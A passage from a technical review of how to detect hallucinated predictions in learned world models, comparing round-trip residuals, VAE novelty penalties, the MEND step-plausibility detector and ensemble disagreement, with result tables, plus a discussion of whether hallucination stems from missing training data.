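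Residuals tend to be larger in scenes with a lot of movement. Hansen and Wang therefore divide $u_r$ by $m$, the typical change in the latent from one step to the next in that task. They compute $m$ as an average over the task's recordings, or keep a running estimate while collecting new data.

Decoding and re-encoding a latent rarely returns it exactly, even when it came from a real frame, because the decoder loses detail. On the ten familiar tasks, the average corrected residual was 1.33. A developer therefore needs a baseline. They could compute the residual for many held-out real frames and flag a rollout latent only if its residual exceeds, say, 95% of those values. A blurry decoder, like the one Bansal and colleagues trained for Push-T, would probably have such a high baseline that small departures would go unflagged.

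Real frames may also be too strict a baseline. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) point out that training on squared error makes even a predictor's correct outputs slightly unusual. They built a related detector that takes its baseline from predictions known to be correct.

### The residual in the circle example

The circle example shows which errors the residual can detect. Suppose the encoder computes the average position of the bright pixels, which is $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ for a single object at angle $\theta$. Each row of the table is one of the four cases from the beginning of the report.

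| Case | Rollout latent | True latent | Render | Re-encoded latent | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and right | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Sharp object at 0° | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Familiar and wrong | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Sharp object at 0° | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, drawn badly | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | Two faint objects at ±60° | (0.5, 0) | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, drawn cleanly | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | Sharp object at 0° | (1, 0) | 0.5 |

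The residual flags unfamiliar latents that the decoder renders as clean images. These are the most useful cases to catch, because a viewer can't detect them from the picture.

This signal misses the latent that is wrong but familiar. The model places the object a quarter of the way round the track from its true position, and the latent drift is 1.41, but neither the latent nor the image decoded from it is unusual.

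The residual also misses the faint double image, because averaging the positions of the two copies gives exactly the latent that the decoder received. But an encoder that has never processed such a picture might return something very different, so the residual will sometimes catch bad drawings too, though a viewer can often see those without help.

A residual of zero therefore means that the encoder would map the decoded picture back to the same latent, but it doesn't guarantee that the picture could occur. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (Fumero, Moschella and colleagues, 2025) found that latents repeatedly decoded and re-encoded often settle at fixed points, where the residual is zero. Under idealised conditions, each round trip moves a latent towards regions where training data are denser, which supports using the residual as a sign of unfamiliarity. But in image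 models that compressed pictures to 16 numbers or fewer, many fixed points decoded to near-copies of training images.

Fumero and colleagues also detected unfamiliar photographs by measuring how far the whole path of repeated round trips lay from the fixed points reached by training images. The AUROC (the chance that an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one, with 0.5 equal to guessing) was 0.91 to 0.93 on four sets of photographs. They did not test predicted latents, but the same procedure would work on a rollout.

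The residual would detect the redrawn maze if the latent still contained the real walls and the decoder replaced them, because re-encoding the picture would give a different latent. If the encoder had instead given the unseen maze the latent of a training maze, the residual would be small, since the picture would be faithful to the wrong latent. On the unseen tasks, the average corrected residual was 3.86, so the encoder can't have been replacing every unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. Comparing the current frame with its reconstruction would detect both kinds of replacement.

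### How well the residual predicts a bad rollout

Hansen and Wang tested two more signals, neither of which uses the decoder. *Flow instability* measures how much the predictor's estimate of the finished latent is still changing in the second half of its denoising steps. *Seed variance* measures how much the predicted latent differs when the predictor starts from different random noise with the same history and action. Seed variance should also be high when the future itself is uncertain, as with the random bounces that Porcher and colleagues simulated, so a high value doesn't always indicate a fault.

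They ran the model on 9,000 held-out clips of 24 frames. They scored each clip as the PSNR of the decoded rollout minus the PSNR of a video that repeats the last real frame. All three signals, corrected for motion, had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this score, so higher signals tended to accompany worse rollouts.

They also tested how well each signal picked out the tasks on which the model failed. The table gives AUROC values.

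| Signal | Model ignores actions | Rollout no better than a still frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, corrected for motion | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, corrected for motion | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed variance, corrected for motion | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, uncorrected | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to the nearest training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
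| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Scene motion alone was slightly better than the residual at detecting rollouts no better than a still frame, presumably because repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little moves. Dividing the residual by motion also raises the signal in those scenes. Suppose two tasks have the same raw residual of 0.2, but the latent typically moves by 1.0 per step in one and by 0.1 in the other. The corrected residuals are 0.2 and 2.0. The slower task looks ten times worse, and its rollouts are also more likely to lose to a still frame, even if the decoder works equally well on both.

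Some of the −0.80 correlation may therefore reflect how slow a scene is. All three signals have the same divisor, which weakens Hansen and Wang's argument that the agreement between them is evidence that each detects something real. The evidence is better for ignored actions, where the residual clearly outperformed motion alone (0.887 against 0.803). Comparing raw residuals with physical errors within a single task would be a stronger test.

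The AUROC values also describe whole tasks. They show that the residual can help a developer find tasks where the model is unreliable, but they don't measure how often an alarm about a single render would be correct.

### Novelty detection during planning

Another approach tests the latent without decoding it into an image. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, extended DINO-WM with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Their VAE takes latents rather than images, and was trained on latents encoded from the world model's training images. It should reconstruct familiar latents well and unfamiliar ones badly.

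The planner adds this reconstruction error to the usual cost of a plan:

$$\text{cost} = \lVert \hat z_T - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2 + w \sum_{t} \lVert \hat z_t - \mathrm{VAE}(\hat z_t) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat z_T$ is the final predicted latent. Both terms are averaged over the numbers in the latent. The weight $w$ determines how strongly the planner avoids unfamiliar latents, including those in the middle of a plan. Hi-LeWM's planner had no such term, and its first predicted latent was poor even though its last one almost matched the goal.

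Jing and Boularias deliberately used small training sets, of as few as 100 trajectories, for three simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves loose particles, a rope or a cloth. The table gives the distance between the final and intended shapes, averaged over five scenes, so lower is better.

| Task | DINO-WM alone ($w = 0$) | $w = 0.125$ | $w = 0.25$ | $w = 0.375$ | $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
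| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

Eleven of the twelve settings with the VAE beat DINO-WM alone. The headline improvements of 7%, 27% and 42% use the best weight for each task, which probably overstates the benefit. The results are also noisy, as the cloth row suggests, because each task has only five scenes. Still, the consistent gains are reasonable evidence that avoiding unfamiliar latents helps a planner when data are scarce.

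They also decoded the predictions and found that plans made with the VAE looked closer to what really happened. The predictions may have become more accurate, the latents easier to decode, or both. The VAE can't separate these explanations because it never uses the decoded picture. A high VAE error indicates that a latent is unfamiliar, whereas a high round-trip residual shows that the picture and the latent don't match.

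Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their method discourages the planner from entering any unseen state, including useful ones. A low VAE error is also weaker evidence that a latent is correct once the planner is minimising that error, because the planner may find wrong latents that the VAE reconstructs well.

### Checking whether a step is possible

The VAE and the round-trip residual each use one latent at a time. MEND, the detector built by Alrasheed and colleagues, also uses the latent from the previous step. Its network, trained on real transitions, estimates how far and in which direction a predicted latent would have to move to plausibly follow the previous one, and a large distance is a warning.

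This can catch some familiar latents that are wrong. Suppose the object on the circular track can move at most 30 degrees per step and is now at 90 degrees. A prediction of $(1, 0)$ puts it at 0 degrees. The latent is ordinary and its round-trip residual is zero, but the step is impossible. If the model predicts 60 degrees and the object moves to 120, both steps are possible, so the detector can't flag the error. More generally, Alrasheed and colleagues describe an error along the set of reachable states as indistinguishable from a valid alternative future.

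MEND was tested on frozen DINO-WM models for two navigation tasks, with the half of predictions that had the larger errors counted as wrong. Its AUROC was 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple density estimate. This makes MEND useful, but far from reliable enough to approve a robot's action. MEND also identifies suspect image patches, and scored 0.71 and 0.87 on a precision measure where random guessing gives 0.50. A developer could mark those patches on the render.

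Another warning signal tested was the mismatch between the real action and the action estimated from the two latents. It did no better than chance (0.49) on Wall. The predictor had received the action as input, so even its wrong predictions were generally consistent with that action.

### Predictors that agree on the wrong future

Ensemble disagreement needs no decoder either. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three DINO-WM predictors on different samples of Push-T recordings and measured how much the predictions differed. They used a separate probe to convert each predicted latent into a block position, then compared that position with the simulator's.

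For one-step predictions under normal conditions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error in block position. In free-running rollouts, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15, so the signal was weakest for long predictions, where it is most useful for planning.

They then changed the simulated world partway through 200 rollouts. The predictors kept receiving real frames and predicted one step ahead, so their predictions could reflect the change. Each number in the table is a ratio to the same rollout without the change.

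| Change | Error in block position | Ensemble disagreement | Gap between predicted and next real latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor becomes slippery | 2.79 | 0.77 | 2.08 |
| Friction between robot and block rises | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| An unseen shove moves the block 80 pixels | 11.2 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal rollouts went off in only 2% of slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any of the physical changes did. The shove figures are for the moment of the shove, before the predictors had received any sign of it. Two steps later, when the predictors' input frames included the moved block, disagreement was 26% lower than without the shove.

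A small classifier given the same three frames as the predictors could tell the slippery floor from the normal one with an AUROC of 0.77, so the predictors had some evidence that the floor was slippery. But when Khan and Šiljak removed all motion by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, the one-step error changed by at most a few percent. Using earlier frames from a different scene raised it by 6 to 65%. The predictors evidently used the block's position but hardly used its motion, so all three kept predicting as if the floor were normal, and their predictions differed little.

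Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble wouldn't solve this, because every member would still lack the relevant information. They trained their three predictors for only about 5% as many steps as the released DINO-WM model, but the released model ignored motion in the same way. The result covers one task and one type of predictor.

A decoded prediction on the slippery floor would probably show an intact block resting where the usual floor would have stopped it. This is the familiar-but-wrong case again, so the round-trip residual would probably miss it too. In a free-running rollout, no signal computed from the rollout can detect a floor change that happens after the last real frame, because the model's input is the same whether or not the floor changes.

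The measure in the last column of the table responded to all three changes, but computing it requires the next real frame. *When World Models Lie* (2026) also relies on real observations, using them as they arrive to estimate the model's prediction error and adjust which states are treated as safe. This can stop a robot from continuing with a bad plan, but it can't warn about an imagined future before the robot starts to act.

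### Is hallucination mainly a problem of missing data?

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is primarily a problem of data coverage and concentrates in situations the training data rarely include. Their strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which they collected 50 trajectories for each of the ten unseen tasks and ten familiar ones, choosing actions in several ways, and trained the tokenizer and predictor on this data. One way was to imagine many action sequences with the world model and carry out those with the highest round-trip residuals.

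In the table, the rollout gain is the PSNR advantage over repeating the last frame. The planning score runs from 0 to 1.

| New data | Residual, unseen tasks | Rollout gain, unseen tasks (dB) | Planning score, unseen tasks | Rollout gain, familiar tasks (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.77 | −12.52 | 0.276 | +4.24 |
| Agent does nothing | 1.49 | +0.66 | 0.163 | +5.30 |
| Random actions | 1.20 | +2.66 | 0.228 | +5.17 |
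| Actions with high residuals | 1.14 | +3.00 | 0.325 | +5.24 |
| Trained agents | 1.13 | +2.84 | 0.362 | +5.21 |
| People playing | 1.00 | +3.89 | 0.362 | +5.05 |

The case for coverage is strong on the unseen tasks. A small amount of data turned very bad rollouts into useful ones, and varied actions helped much more than doing nothing. Broader visual training also helped. Wan 2.1, an existing tokenizer trained on far more video, reconstructed the unseen tasks at 36.6 dB without extra training.

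The claim fits the familiar tasks less well. On those tasks, data from an agent that did nothing improved rollouts as much as any other kind, although it adds almost no new situations. Extra training on those tasks probably explains most of the gain. Hansen and Wang also rebalanced the original data by sampling all tasks equally, so that long video games no longer dominated, but the effect was modest. Rebalancing the predictor's data as well as the tokenizer's improved rollouts by a further 0.46 dB, which lowered squared error by about 10%.

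A lower residual did not guarantee better plans either. Random actions cut the residual on unseen tasks by two thirds, but the planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. That drop may be noise, since each task had three test episodes, but there is no evidence here that the better pictures helped the planner.

Simple measures of coverage also predicted failure poorly. The number of training frames for a task was barely better than guessing. Frame count is a crude measure, since a thousand similar frames cover little, but Vakalis found that distance from the training data was also a weak predictor. For TD-MPC2, that distance had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the error at the end of a rollout, compared with 0.78 for ensemble disagreement. For LeWorldModel, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.42.

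Some errors arise even where data are plentiful. As the physical errors in Berger and colleagues' rollouts grew, the rollouts drifted towards latents that the training data covered well. Squared-error training also leads a predictor to average over several possible futures, and more recordings of the same random event would only make that average more precise.

The slippery floor could count as missing data in a broader sense, since the Push-T recordings contain only one set of physical conditions. Khan and Šiljak expect training with varied friction to fix that particular failure. But the images and actions on the slippery floor resembled the training data, so a developer who checked only for unfamiliar inputs would not have known which data to collect.
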